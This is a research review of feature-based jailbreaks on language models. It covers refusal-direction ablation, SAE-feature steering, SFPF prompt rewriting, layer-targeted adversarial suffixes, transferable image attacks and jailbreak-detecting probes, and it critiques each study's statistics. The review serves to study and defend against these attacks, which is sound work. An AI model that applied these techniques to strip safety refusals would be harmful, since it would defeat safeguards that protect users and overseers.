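# Layer choice and prompt dependence in feature-based jailbreak attacks on large language models

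## Layers, features and what counts as a successful attack

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks change only the wording of the prompt, for example by wrapping the request in a story or adding a string of odd characters after it. A feature-based jailbreak uses the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a reply. The attacker either changes those numbers while the model runs, or uses what they learn from such changes to write a new prompt.

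A feature edit that stops a model from refusing one request can fail on the next, and an edit that works at one layer may do almost nothing at another. Researchers disagree about which layers matter. Some of that disagreement reflects real differences between models, but some probably comes from differences in which features researchers edit, how strongly they edit them and what they count as success.

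### How a model arrives at a refusal

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers: 32 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write the step for one token as

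x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where x(l−1) is the vector that enters layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The value of x at a given layer is the token's activation there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as the channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. An edit after layer 10 therefore carries forward into layer 11 and everything beyond, while the first ten layers have already done their work on that token.

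An attack can edit a layer's MLP output or the residual stream. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that a single attention or MLP output is typically a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in that output is a small error for the rest of the network. Two papers can therefore both report an edit "at layer 12" but have made edits of very different sizes, if one changed the MLP output and the other changed the residual stream.

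Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because models differ in how many layers they have. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) converts them to relative depth, δ = ℓ/(L − 1), where ℓ is the layer number, counted from 0, and L is the total number of layers. Layer 20 is 80% of the way through the smallest of Google's Gemma 2 models, which has 26 layers, but just under halfway through the 9B version, which has 42.

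After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it and repeats the process. A refusal is a reply that begins with something like "I can't help with that". Developers train models to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer. Both methods grade the model's output and don't specify which layer should register that a request is harmful, so researchers have to find that layer afterwards, and its depth may differ between models. Yu and colleagues concentrate on the last token of the user's turn, where they believe the model settles on refusing or complying.

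### The refusal direction

Much of the work on editing refusals goes back to one result. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Their method needs only averages. Run a set of harmful instructions through the model and average the activations at some layer, do the same for harmless instructions, and subtract:

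r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified one direction in activation space that controlled refusal in each model it studied. This refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing it from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later papers, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), dispute that one direction covers every kind of refusal, but the 2024 method remains the common reference point.

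Erasing a direction is a form of ablation. If r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the edit is

x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

where r̂·x measures how far the activation already points along r̂. The size of this edit depends on the prompt: where an activation has little of the direction in it, there is little to remove. Yu and colleagues found in early experiments that setting the component to zero damaged the model's performance, so they reset it to its average value on harmless prompts instead. "Ablation" thus covers at least two operations.

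The meaning of "refusal direction" also varies. Yu and colleagues contrast harmful with harmless instructions, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. Models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, so the two contrasts may yield different vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

Subtracting averages requires someone to choose two groups of prompts in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) dispenses with that choice. It is a small network that learns, from a large body of ordinary text, to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions. In the notation that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, share with most of the field, it has two steps:

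f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first step, encoding, turns the activation x into a long list f(x) with one number per feature. The function σ sets most of those numbers to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. The second step, decoding, rebuilds the activation by multiplying each active feature's direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, by that feature's number and adding the results. Training penalises both the gap between x and its reconstruction x̂ and the number of active features. The list is much longer than the activation. For example, the SAE that the company Goodfire trained for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, according to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026).

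Features often have labels based on the text that activates them. A label is a hypothesis about what activates the feature, and it is weaker evidence about what the model will do when someone manually increases the feature's activation.

The reconstruction x̂ is also never exact, so an experimenter who replaces the original activation x with an edited x̂ changes more than the chosen feature. Adding the feature's direction to x instead avoids this. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction errors in the residual stream reduced the model's predictive accuracy more than those in an MLP output.

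Each standard SAE describes one place in one model, which limits what researchers can learn about differences between layers. Goodfire's SAE covers layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, so *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which used that SAE, tested features only at that layer. Google DeepMind has done the most to cover more layers in its own open models. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, and McDougall and colleagues covered every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3, at the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

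With a direction in hand, from an SAE or anywhere else, the attack itself is one addition. Activation steering replaces the activation x with

x′ = x + αv

where v is a vector of length 1 and α is the steering strength. The model then carries on from x′ as if it had computed that value itself. The vector can be an SAE feature, the refusal direction (with a negative α, to push away from refusal) or an arrow picked at random.

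### How large is an edit?

The effect of a given α depends on the length of the activations. Take an activation with only two components, (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Adding 2.5 units along the first axis gives (5.5, 4), a change equal to 50% of the original length, and rotates the vector by about 17 degrees. At a later layer the activation might be (30, 40), with length 50. Adding the same 2.5 units is now a change of only 5% and rotates the vector by about 2 degrees. The experimenter would have to add 25 units to get the same rotation as before. The rotation matters more than the distance because each layer normalises the stream before using it, which removes much of the information about length.

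Activations grow with depth. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model tested and attributes it to each layer adding its output to the residual stream. An earlier forum post, *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), put the rate at about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, which compounds to roughly a factor of eight over the model's 48 layers. Using the same steering coefficient α at every layer would therefore have a negligible effect at one layer and an overwhelming effect at another, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). Even so, the convention is to express α in raw units, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

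The consequence for a layer sweep, in which the experimenter repeats one edit at many layers, is awkward. With a fixed raw strength the late layers will tend to look robust, when the experiment may barely have touched them. Layers can be compared only at matched relative strength. Raj defines this as

η = ‖αv‖ / r(ℓ)

the length of the added vector divided by r(ℓ), the average length of unedited activations at layer ℓ. Korznikov and colleagues do much the same thing when they set α as a multiple of the layer's average activation length.

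*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* divides by the length of each token's own activation instead. This matters for explaining why prompts differ, because the same push is a larger relative change to a shorter activation. If the layer average is 5, a push of 2.5 is 50% of the average, but it changes a token whose activation has length 4 by 62.5% and one with length 6 by about 42%. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found fairly uniform lengths at the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models and much more variation in Gemma. Some apparent differences between prompts in Gemma could therefore come from differences in the relative size of the push.

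Matching the relative strength of two edits is necessary but not sufficient, because edits of equal size can still do unequal damage to the model's other abilities. Raj therefore also caps the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks. Of the nonzero settings chosen under a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% still changed the target behaviour and stayed within the limit on fresh data. Under a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

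### Edits inside the model and edits that become text

Feature-based attacks come in two kinds, which require different access. An edit made while the model runs requires control over its activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that control, but the user of a commercial chatbot normally does not, unless the provider offers a steering interface. Korznikov and colleagues describe steering a production model through a public steering interface.

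The other kind of attack ends in an ordinary prompt. The attacker uses an open model to find an internal change that weakens refusal, then looks for wording that has a similar effect. Anyone can then send that wording to any model that accepts text, including closed ones. Yu and colleagues found some evidence that prompts can have this effect. They applied four existing prompt attacks to three open models and compared the average shift in activations with the shift that removing the refusal direction would cause. The two shifts aligned far better than chance in all but the earliest layers. When they restored the refusal component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

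That evidence goes from prompts to activations, but the attacker needs to go from activations to prompts. Steering can produce activations that no prompt would produce, so a successful edit does not guarantee that a matching prompt exists. A prompt that works on the model used to design it also may not work on others, although Yu and colleagues cite one attack, GCG, whose prompts did transfer from small open models to larger proprietary ones. "Layer" also means something different in each kind of attack. It is where the attacker intervenes in a direct edit, but only where the attacker looked while designing a prompt, since text enters at the first layer and affects every layer.

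### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that end in harmful compliance:

ASR = (replies judged harmful) / (all replies)

Korznikov and colleagues call this measure the compliance rate. In their experiments, the rate without steering was 0% for every model and prompt, so they can attribute any success to steering. If a model already answers some of the requests without steering, only the increase counts as the attack's success.

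The meaning of an ASR also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the larger of Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, each attempt applies one of 1,000 steering vectors to one of 100 requests. An ASR of 5% across all these combinations could mean that every vector works on the same five requests, so success depends on the prompt, or that one vector in twenty works on every request, so success depends on the vector.

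Reading 100,000 replies by hand is impractical, so researchers use a judge model, a second language model that labels each reply as harmful or safe. Korznikov and colleagues checked their judge against human raters and report 94% precision, meaning that about 94 of every 100 replies it labelled harmful were harmful. Precision does not measure how many harmful replies the judge labelled safe.

Their judge also counts incoherent replies as safe. That is reasonable, since gibberish helps no one do harm, but it means a low ASR can occur either because the model still refused or because the edit damaged its ability to write. Arditi and colleagues separate these cases better by reporting both a refusal score, based on stock refusal phrases, and a safety score from a classifier that looks for harmful content. Under these measures, a garbled reply counts as neither a refusal nor harmful.

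Four sets of requests recur in this literature. AdvBench (Zou et al., 2023) is a collection of harmful instructions, 500 of which Yu and colleagues used to compute their refusal direction. They ran their attacks on 400 malicious requests from HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024), which includes its own classifier for judging replies. JailbreakBench (Chao et al., 2024) has 100 harmful prompts in ten categories. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* takes its refused and non-refused prompts from BeaverTails (Ji et al., 2023), a safety dataset. An ASR measured on one of these sets can't be assumed to hold on another, because the requests differ and often the judge does too.

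## Experiments that turn edited features into new prompts

To use an internal edit against a chatbot that accepts only text or images, an attacker has to find an input with a similar effect. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) divides jailbreak prompts into wrappers, which put a template or extra text around the original request, and rewriters, which rephrase the request itself. Researchers have used a model's internals to build both kinds. The attempt that relies most directly on SAE features is a rewriter, and it reportedly works better at one layer than at the others.

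### Rewriting a prompt with an SAE

*Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called the Sparse Feature Perturbation Framework (SFPF). SFPF passes a harmful request through a model, encodes one layer's activations with an SAE and raises the features that were strong in earlier successful attack prompts. To turn the result back into text, it replaces each altered activation vector with a token whose input embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer, points in a similar direction.

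Shu and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the MLP output of each of 15 layers in Llama-2-7b-chat, a 32-layer Meta model from 2023. They used a public set of prompt-injection examples and some private company data. They count layers from 0, so their layer 17 is the eighteenth, about 55% of the way through the model.

The tests of the rewritten prompts used a different, larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave each reply a safety score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. A score below 0.7 counted as a successful jailbreak.

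The experiments tested SFPF both alone and on prompts from two existing attacks. DRA disguises a harmful request and gets the model to reconstruct it. The other, called Adaptive in the paper, puts the request into a long template of rules for the reply.

| Prompts sent to Qwen3-32B | ASR | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10% | 0.923 |
| SFPF | 29% | 0.855 |
| DRA | 73% | 0.307 |
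| DRA + SFPF | 79% | 0.459 |
| Adaptive | 77% | 0.228 |
| Adaptive + SFPF | 95% | 0.085 |

Adding SFPF to DRA produced more successful attacks but, on average, safer replies. Both can happen because the ASR counts every reply that scores below 0.7 as one jailbreak, whether it scores 0.65 or 0, while the mean depends on the exact scores. If every failed attack scored 1.0, the 27% that failed without SFPF would contribute 0.27 to the mean of 0.307. That leaves 0.037 for the 73% that succeeded, an average of about 0.05 each. With SFPF, the failures would contribute 0.21 to the mean of 0.459, and the successes would average about 0.32. SFPF would then have pushed a few more replies below the threshold while making the typical success much milder.

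The 6-point gain on DRA, from 73% to 79%, may also be noise. Shu and colleagues don't state how many prompts they tested, but if they used 100 and the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points. The other two gains, of 19 and 18 points, would each be more than three standard errors and hard to attribute to chance.

SFPF's own figures aren't quite consistent, though. The safety scores have a mean of 0.855 and a spread of ±0.319. If that spread is a standard deviation, at most about 22% of the scores can be 0.7 or lower, since no score can exceed 1. The reported ASR is 29%. Perhaps the ASR counts a request as broken if any of several attempts works, but the paper doesn't explain the gap.

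### Is layer 17 special?

Layer 17 had the highest ASR of any layer, at 29%. Shu and colleagues suggest that this layer combines a rich representation of meaning with sensitivity to attacks, and they point to features at layers 9, 11 and 17 that are strongly active on attack prompts. There are at least four other possible explanations for layer 17's high ASR.

The quality of the SAEs could also explain why attacks peaked at layer 17. Reconstruction error stayed within the intended range from layer 3 to layer 17 and tended to rise with depth. At the first and last layers it exceeded 0.5, at least 500 times the top of that range. SFPF replaces the MLP output with the SAE's altered reconstruction, so a poor SAE distorts the output even before any feature is edited. Layer 17 is the deepest layer where the SAE met its target, so the same peak could appear if attacks kept improving with depth but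 the SAEs became too inaccurate to show it. The paper's appendix reports progressively stronger activations at layers 25, 27 and 29, where the SAEs were worse.

The error figures are hard to interpret because they are in raw units, so a layer with small activations can have a small error even if the SAE misses much of what is there. The decoder formula is also unusual in that it sets every negative number in the reconstruction to zero. MLP outputs normally contain many negative numbers, which an SAE built to that formula could never reproduce. The accompanying text describes the decoder as linear, so the mistake may be in the formula rather than in the experiment.

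The size of the edit is a second possible cause. SFPF adds the same amount to every selected feature, so the total push depends on how many features it selects at that layer and how their directions combine. Some layers may have received a larger push than others, but Shu and colleagues don't report the push relative to the usual length of the activations.

A layer could also do well because its vectors convert into usable text, whatever its role in refusal. Input embeddings represent tokens before any layer has processed them, whereas vectors from the middle of the model also reflect context, and those from later layers increasingly reflect the model's prediction of the next token. Finding the nearest input embedding therefore makes more sense for early layers than for later ones, and how badly it garbles a prompt probably varies with depth. Running the conversion at every layer without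 changing any feature would show how much this matters, but the main text reports no such test.

### The best of 15 layers

The last reason is selection. If an experimenter tests many layers and reports the best, chance alone will make the best one look better than it is. Suppose that all 15 layers had a true ASR of 20% and that the experimenter tried each on 100 prompts. The standard error of each measured ASR is

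√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The largest of 15 independent, normally distributed errors is on average about 1.74 standard errors above zero. The best layer would therefore show about

20% + 1.74 × 4% ≈ 27%

even though no layer was better than any other. Shu and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing the nearest token, which makes as many as 30 settings. The best of 30 would show about 28%.

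That assumes the layers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't, because every layer gets the same requests. If the sample contains many easy requests, all the layers will look good together. If the errors of every pair of layers have the same correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 15 layers would show about 25% rather than 27%. The excess also shrinks as the number of prompts grows. With independent errors, the best layer would show about 30% on 50 prompts but 23% on 500.

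Choosing the best of 15 layers can't easily explain the whole effect of SFPF. If every layer had a true ASR of 10%, the same as plain requests, the best one would show only about 15% on 100 prompts, well short of 29%. The rewriting probably raises the ASR, but it is much less certain that layer 17 raises it more than neighbouring layers do.

The standard remedy is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure its attack success rate on another. Shu and colleagues report a 29% success rate for layer 17 both on their validation set and in their comparison of SFPF with other attacks, which suggests that they used the same prompts to choose the layer and to compare the attacks.

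### Did the features matter?

The main text reports no control with randomly chosen features and no comparison with plain paraphrases. Both would be informative, because the rewritten prompts differ from the originals in obvious ways unrelated to attack features. In the appendix's examples, many words appear twice in a row, with stray symbols and fragments of other words between them. Prompts became 66% longer when Shu and colleagues used SFPF alone, and over 50% longer when they added it to DRA or Adaptive. Doubled words and stray fragments might weaken Qwen3-32B's refusals by themselves. If so, random features would work about as well as the chosen ones.

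How SFPF picks features adds to this doubt. It averages each feature's activation over successful attack prompts and keeps the features with the highest averages. It doesn't subtract their averages on harmless prompts, so a feature that is active on almost any text would qualify.

Shu and colleagues tested the stability of this step by running k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into k groups, 30 times at each layer with k set to 1. With a single group, k-means returns the average of all the data, so repeated runs on the same data give the same result, whatever the data or layer. They found almost no variation and present this as evidence that the features are reliable, but the result would be the same for unreliable features.

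The judge may also be unreliable. In one of the appendix's examples, Claude gave the lowest safety score to a reply that agreed to help and then mostly repeated the garbled prompt. Korznikov and colleagues' judge would have counted that reply as safe because it is incoherent. The main text doesn't report a check of Claude's scores against human raters, so it is unclear how often Claude scored incoherent replies as unsafe. Garbled prompts may well produce more garbled replies, in which case the error would favour SFPF over the plain requests.

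Even if layer 17 is the best, it is the best layer of Llama-2-7b-chat for generating text to give to Qwen3-32B. The experiment did not measure Qwen3-32B's activations, and Shu and colleagues don't report whether the features they meant to raise are active in Llama-2-7b-chat when it reads a rewritten prompt.

### Suffixes aimed at several layers

In *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) check what their prompts do inside the model. They leave the request unchanged and search for a short suffix that moves the model's activations from a region associated with refusal to one associated with acceptance. They define these regions in several ways, including with the refusal direction and with probes, which are simple classifiers they train to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their activations.

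They compare their method with GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes the reply start with an agreeable phrase and does not target the model's intermediate layers.

| Model | No attack | GCG | Refusal direction | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 95% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 54% | 84% |

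The advantage over GCG is very large on the two Llama models and small on Qwen2.5. In a separate account of the work, *Subspace Rerouting*, Winninger explains that almost any disturbance seems to break Qwen2.5 1.5B. He aimed suffixes at randomly chosen attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention part) and found that nearly any head in the last layers worked. On Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, only heads he had already linked to safety worked. SFPF lacks this kind of control, although Winninger describes his experiment as limited. He tested no models larger than 3 billion parameters because he was working on a personal computer.

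The gap between the last two columns is odd. Winninger and colleagues found that their probes separated harmful from harmless requests along almost the same direction as the refusal direction, so the two kinds of suffix should have had nearly the same target. Yet the ASR on Llama 3.2 1B was 88% with one and 53% with the other. They suspect that the refusal-direction version used a poorly chosen objective. Searches with similar internal targets can have very different success rates, so a low ASR doesn't show that the target was irrelevant.

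They also varied the number of layers that a suffix had to affect, using Llama 3.2 1B and very short suffixes:

- Aiming at one layer, about a third of the way through the model, failed every time. The suffix did change the probe's verdict from harmful to harmless at that layer, but the verdict changed back in the layers that followed and the model refused.
- Aiming at that layer and another near the end succeeded in 54% of attempts.
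- Aiming at both of those and a third layer in between succeeded in all attempts.

A single-layer result can therefore be misleading, since an experimenter who looked only at the targeted layer would have concluded that the first suffix worked. Winninger and colleagues connect the recovery to their finding that refusal directions are nearly identical between adjacent layers late in the model but less similar earlier. On this account, when a suffix affects only an early layer, the many layers after it can undo the change.

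But the experiment can't separate the effect of targeting more layers from the effect of targeting later ones. The one-layer condition used an early layer, and both of the more successful conditions added later ones. The experiment didn't include a late layer alone, which might have done as well as all three together. Targeting only the early layer can also work, since Winninger describes a suffix that did so and jailbroke the same model. The paper says there was no time to compare enough strategies to draw a conclusion.

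### What the suffixes do to activations

Winninger and colleagues also tested whether steering Llama 3.2 1B produces activations that prompts don't. They compared four conditions on the same harmful requests: no change, a random suffix, a successful suffix from their search, and steering against the refusal direction at four layers.

Steering pushed the activations away from refusal at the edited layers, but they drifted back towards it in the layers between them. With the successful suffixes, the activations stayed on the acceptance side at every layer, including those the search hadn't targeted. In the later layers, the overall distribution of activations under these suffixes resembled that under random suffixes, while the steered activations remained visibly apart.

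This supports the view that prompts and direct edits produce acceptance in different ways. If so, the best layer for one may not be the best for the other. However, the comparison wasn't quite even because, as Winninger concedes, the search aimed for a larger shift than the steering applied. The comparison also used only suffixes that had already succeeded, which would naturally have kept the activations away from refusal.

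Getting the activations into the right region doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. In one run on a single request, the search produced 160 candidate suffixes, and 92 of them worked. The candidate closest to the internal target failed, while many that matched it less well succeeded. Sometimes a suffix changed the subject of the request. Llama answered nearly all the requests about bombs with cake recipes that promised an "explosion" of flavours. The suffix had made these requests harmless, and the probe had presumably registered them as such.

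### Transfer between models

Winninger and colleagues describe the transfer of their suffixes as extremely poor. They tested suffixes from each of the four models on the other three, and in six of the 12 pairs, no suffix worked. The highest transfer rate was 33%, from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 1.5B. Even between the two Llama models, transfer was 16% from the smaller to the larger and zero the other way.

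The rates for Qwen2.5 also overstate the attack's effect, because that model answers 12% of harmful requests with no attack. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on it 13% of the time and those from Gemma 6%, so there is no sign that either made the model more likely to answer.

An attack tailored to one model's internal geometry might transfer poorly to other models. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied transfer on a larger scale with ordinary GCG suffixes, generating 100 suffixes for each of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts on each of four models. Suffixes transferred better from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 3B than in the opposite direction, the same asymmetry as in Winninger and colleagues' much smaller experiment. Perhaps a suffix has to be stronger to work on a model that refuses more reliably,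 and the extra strength carries over to other models. Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5 is easy to jailbreak.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred successfully more often when the request without a suffix had a small component along the refusal direction and when the suffix pushed the activation strongly away from that direction. Less consistently across models, successful transfer was also associated with suffixes that caused a large shift at right angles to the refusal direction. Similarity of meaning between the prompt that produced a suffix and the prompt that received it mattered little, accounting for less than 5% of the variation in success within a single language model. A statistical model that also included which prompt and which suffix were involved accounted for between 61% and 79%.

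Many suffixes work on some requests, and some suffixes work on many requests. A suffix can even fail on the request it came from but succeed on others. The ASR for transferred prompts therefore depends heavily on which requests and suffixes the experimenter chose.

SFPF prompts made with Llama-2-7b-chat raise the ASR on Qwen3-32B from 10% without an attack to 29%. Shu and colleagues don't report an ASR on Llama-2-7b-chat, which makes it harder to judge how well the attack transfers. The prompts may have transferred because the two models share features, or because garbled text affects both.

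### Image attacks and early layers

When a model accepts images as well as text, an attacker can make tiny changes to an image's pixels until the model complies with a harmful request. Such images almost always work on the model used to design them but seldom on others. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) attribute this poor transfer to the images relying on early-layer features that are specific to one model.

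Their evidence comes from blending experiments on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that accepts images. At a given layer, they mixed the features of a successful attack image with those of an ordinary image and checked whether the attack still worked. It worked at layer 31 with 40% of the mix coming from the ordinary image, but at layer 11 it needed more than 90% to come from the attack image. They then blended pairs of successful attacks. The blends worked in the late layers but failed in the early ones, as though each attack occupied a small region of its own. A second model, InstructBLIP, also showed narrower regions in earlier layers.

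The number of layers that follow a change may explain at least part of this pattern. A change at layer 11 passes through 20 more layers before it reaches layer 31, and each can amplify it, while a change at layer 31 is close to the output and has little room to grow. Early layers might therefore look fragile for any finely tuned input, whether or not its features are specific to one model. Lin and colleagues chose blending to remove differences in scale between layers, but it doesn't remove this difference in amplification.

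A better test is to reduce the reliance on early layers and see whether transfer improves. FORCE reduces this reliance by searching for images that keep working over a wider region of early-layer features. It also reduces the influence of fine-grained pixel patterns, which Lin and colleagues consider another source of poor transfer. They made 100 attack images, tried them on each request, and counted a request as broken if any image worked.

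On Idefics3, another open model, the combined method raised the ASR from 53% to 64% over 100 requests. The early-layer part alone raised it to 55%, a gain that could easily be chance, and the pixel-pattern part alone raised it to 59%. Adding the early-layer part to the pixel-pattern part raised the ASR by five points, so it may contribute something, but most of the improvement can't clearly be attributed to it.

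Transfer to commercial models remained rare. On the same 100 requests, the ASR rose from 1% to 2% on both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 and stayed at 10% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lin and colleagues report an average improvement of 70% across these models and their three sets of requests, but that average counts a rise from 1% to 2% as a 100% improvement. At such low rates, one misjudged reply can double the result. In the example they print as a success on GPT-5, the model answers a different question from the one they asked.

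## What probes find in the activations of jailbreak prompts

Winninger and colleagues used probes to design their suffixes. Other researchers train probes on existing jailbreak prompts to find the layers where a successful attack differs from a failed one or from an ordinary request. Their answers range from the first few layers to the last few, largely because they compared different kinds of prompts. A layer where a probe distinguishes prompts accurately can still be a poor place to intervene.

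### How a probe works

To train a probe at a given layer, a researcher runs many labelled prompts through the model and records the activation x at that layer, usually at the prompt's last token. The simplest probe is linear:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where p is the estimated probability that the prompt belongs to one of two classes. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead of the weighted sum. The language model itself stays the same throughout. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on prompts it wasn't trained on, then repeats the procedure at other layers.

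If the test set has equal numbers of each class, guessing gives 50% accuracy. An accuracy of 95% means that the activations of the two classes differ in a way a simple classifier can detect, but the difference may not be the one the researcher had in mind. If every jailbreak prompt is long and every ordinary prompt is short, a probe that detects length will score 100%. High accuracy also doesn't show that later layers use the information.

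### Predicting success before the reply begins

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Field and Casper (2024) trained probes to predict whether an attack would work. They gave Google's Gemma 7B 300 harmful requests, each presented plainly and in 35 attack formats, for a total of 10,800 attempts. The probes used only activations from the prompt, at layer 17 of 28. On a set with equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, the linear probe was 93% accurate and the nonlinear one 87%.

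Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) published an expanded version under the same title that covers five models. Its probes were again highly accurate on the kinds of attack they were trained on.

Some of the probe's 93% accuracy probably comes from recognising the attack format. Success rates on Gemma varied widely by format. One that precedes the request with five invented dialogues worked 83% of the time, while the median format worked 4% of the time. Nine formats had rates of 10% or more and account for about 831 successes. If the other formats and the plain requests averaged 3%, they would add about 243. A classifier that knew only the format and predicted success for the best eight would then identify 75% of the successes and 84% of the failures, for an accuracy of about 79% on balanced data. The probe therefore detected more than the format, but perhaps not much more. It could also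 have learned which requests are easy, since a random split would normally put the same request in both the training and test sets.

Kirch and colleagues then left one attack format out of training and tested the probes on it. On average the probes did only a little better than guessing, and on some formats they did worse. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. The probes may instead have relied on recognising formats, which doesn't help when every test prompt uses the same unfamiliar one. Some scores below 50% may also be noise. A format that succeeded 30 times gives a balanced test set of only 60 prompts, for which the standard error is about 6 percentage points.

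The 2025 version also tested probes at layers other than the one they were trained on. Accuracy fell with the distance between the layers, and probes transferred better from earlier layers to later ones than in the reverse direction. This asymmetry is expected because the residual stream usually keeps what early layers add, whereas a late-layer probe may depend on information that the early layers haven't computed yet.

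The asymmetry could also arise partly because activations grow longer in later layers. Suppose that at a late layer the weighted sum w·x is −10 for failures and 30 for successes, so the probe's cutoff is 10. At an early layer with activations one-eighth as long, the sums are −1.25 and 3.75. Both are below 10, so the late-layer probe labels every prompt a failure when applied to the early layer. The early-layer probe has a cutoff of 1.25, which still separates the late-layer sums of −10 and 30. Either way, the asymmetry doesn't show that early layers matter more for jailbreaks.

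### Where jailbreak prompts diverge

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compared the activations of jailbreak and benign prompts in eight models. At each layer, they compressed the activations across all tokens into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a classifier on those numbers. The classifiers reliably separated the two kinds of prompts from early layers onwards.

Three of the eight models were base models, which are not trained to refuse requests. The classifier worked on them too, so it was probably detecting a kind of text rather than a decision about safety. Most of the jailbreak prompts gave the model a persona or told it to ignore its rules, so their style alone would distinguish them from ordinary requests. Kadali and Papalexakis don't describe matching the two sets of prompts for style or length. Length may also have entered the classifier's data directly,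 because prompts of different lengths have to be padded or cut to fit in one array.

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an older study, matched its prompts much more closely and found a later divergence. The researchers started with 50 jailbreak prompts from two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN. They changed as few tokens as they could to turn each one into a harmful prompt that the model refused, and swapped the harmful words to make a harmless version. All three versions had similar activations in roughly the first ten of 32 layers. The harmless version then diverged, while the jailbreak and refused versions remained similar to each other until the late layers.

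Zhao and colleagues infer that jailbreaks work mainly by interfering with later layers. However, late layers increasingly represent the next token, and these prompts were chosen so that the model refuses one but not the other. Their late activations would therefore have to differ even if the jailbreak took effect in earlier layers.

A probe can separate activations even when they are very similar. For example, the activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A probe that uses only the second number separates them perfectly. Jailbreak prompts could therefore be easy to classify at an early layer even though their activations are almost the same as those of refused prompts.

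In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on plain harmful requests and similarly worded safe ones, then applied them to successful jailbreaks from seven attacks. On Llama-2-7b, the probes approached 99% accuracy on plain requests from about layer 10. They classified most jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers, but the results varied by attack in the last ten. Prompts that hid the request in nested fiction or a coding task were classified as safe throughout. Prompts from AutoDAN and PAIR, an attack in which one language model refines prompts for another, were classified as harmful by the final layers even though they had worked. With some jailbreaks, the model began by refusing and then complied, so a "harmful" classification could match the opening words of the response but not the outcome.

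The early "safe" verdicts are weak evidence, because they come from layers where the probes were less accurate even on plain requests.

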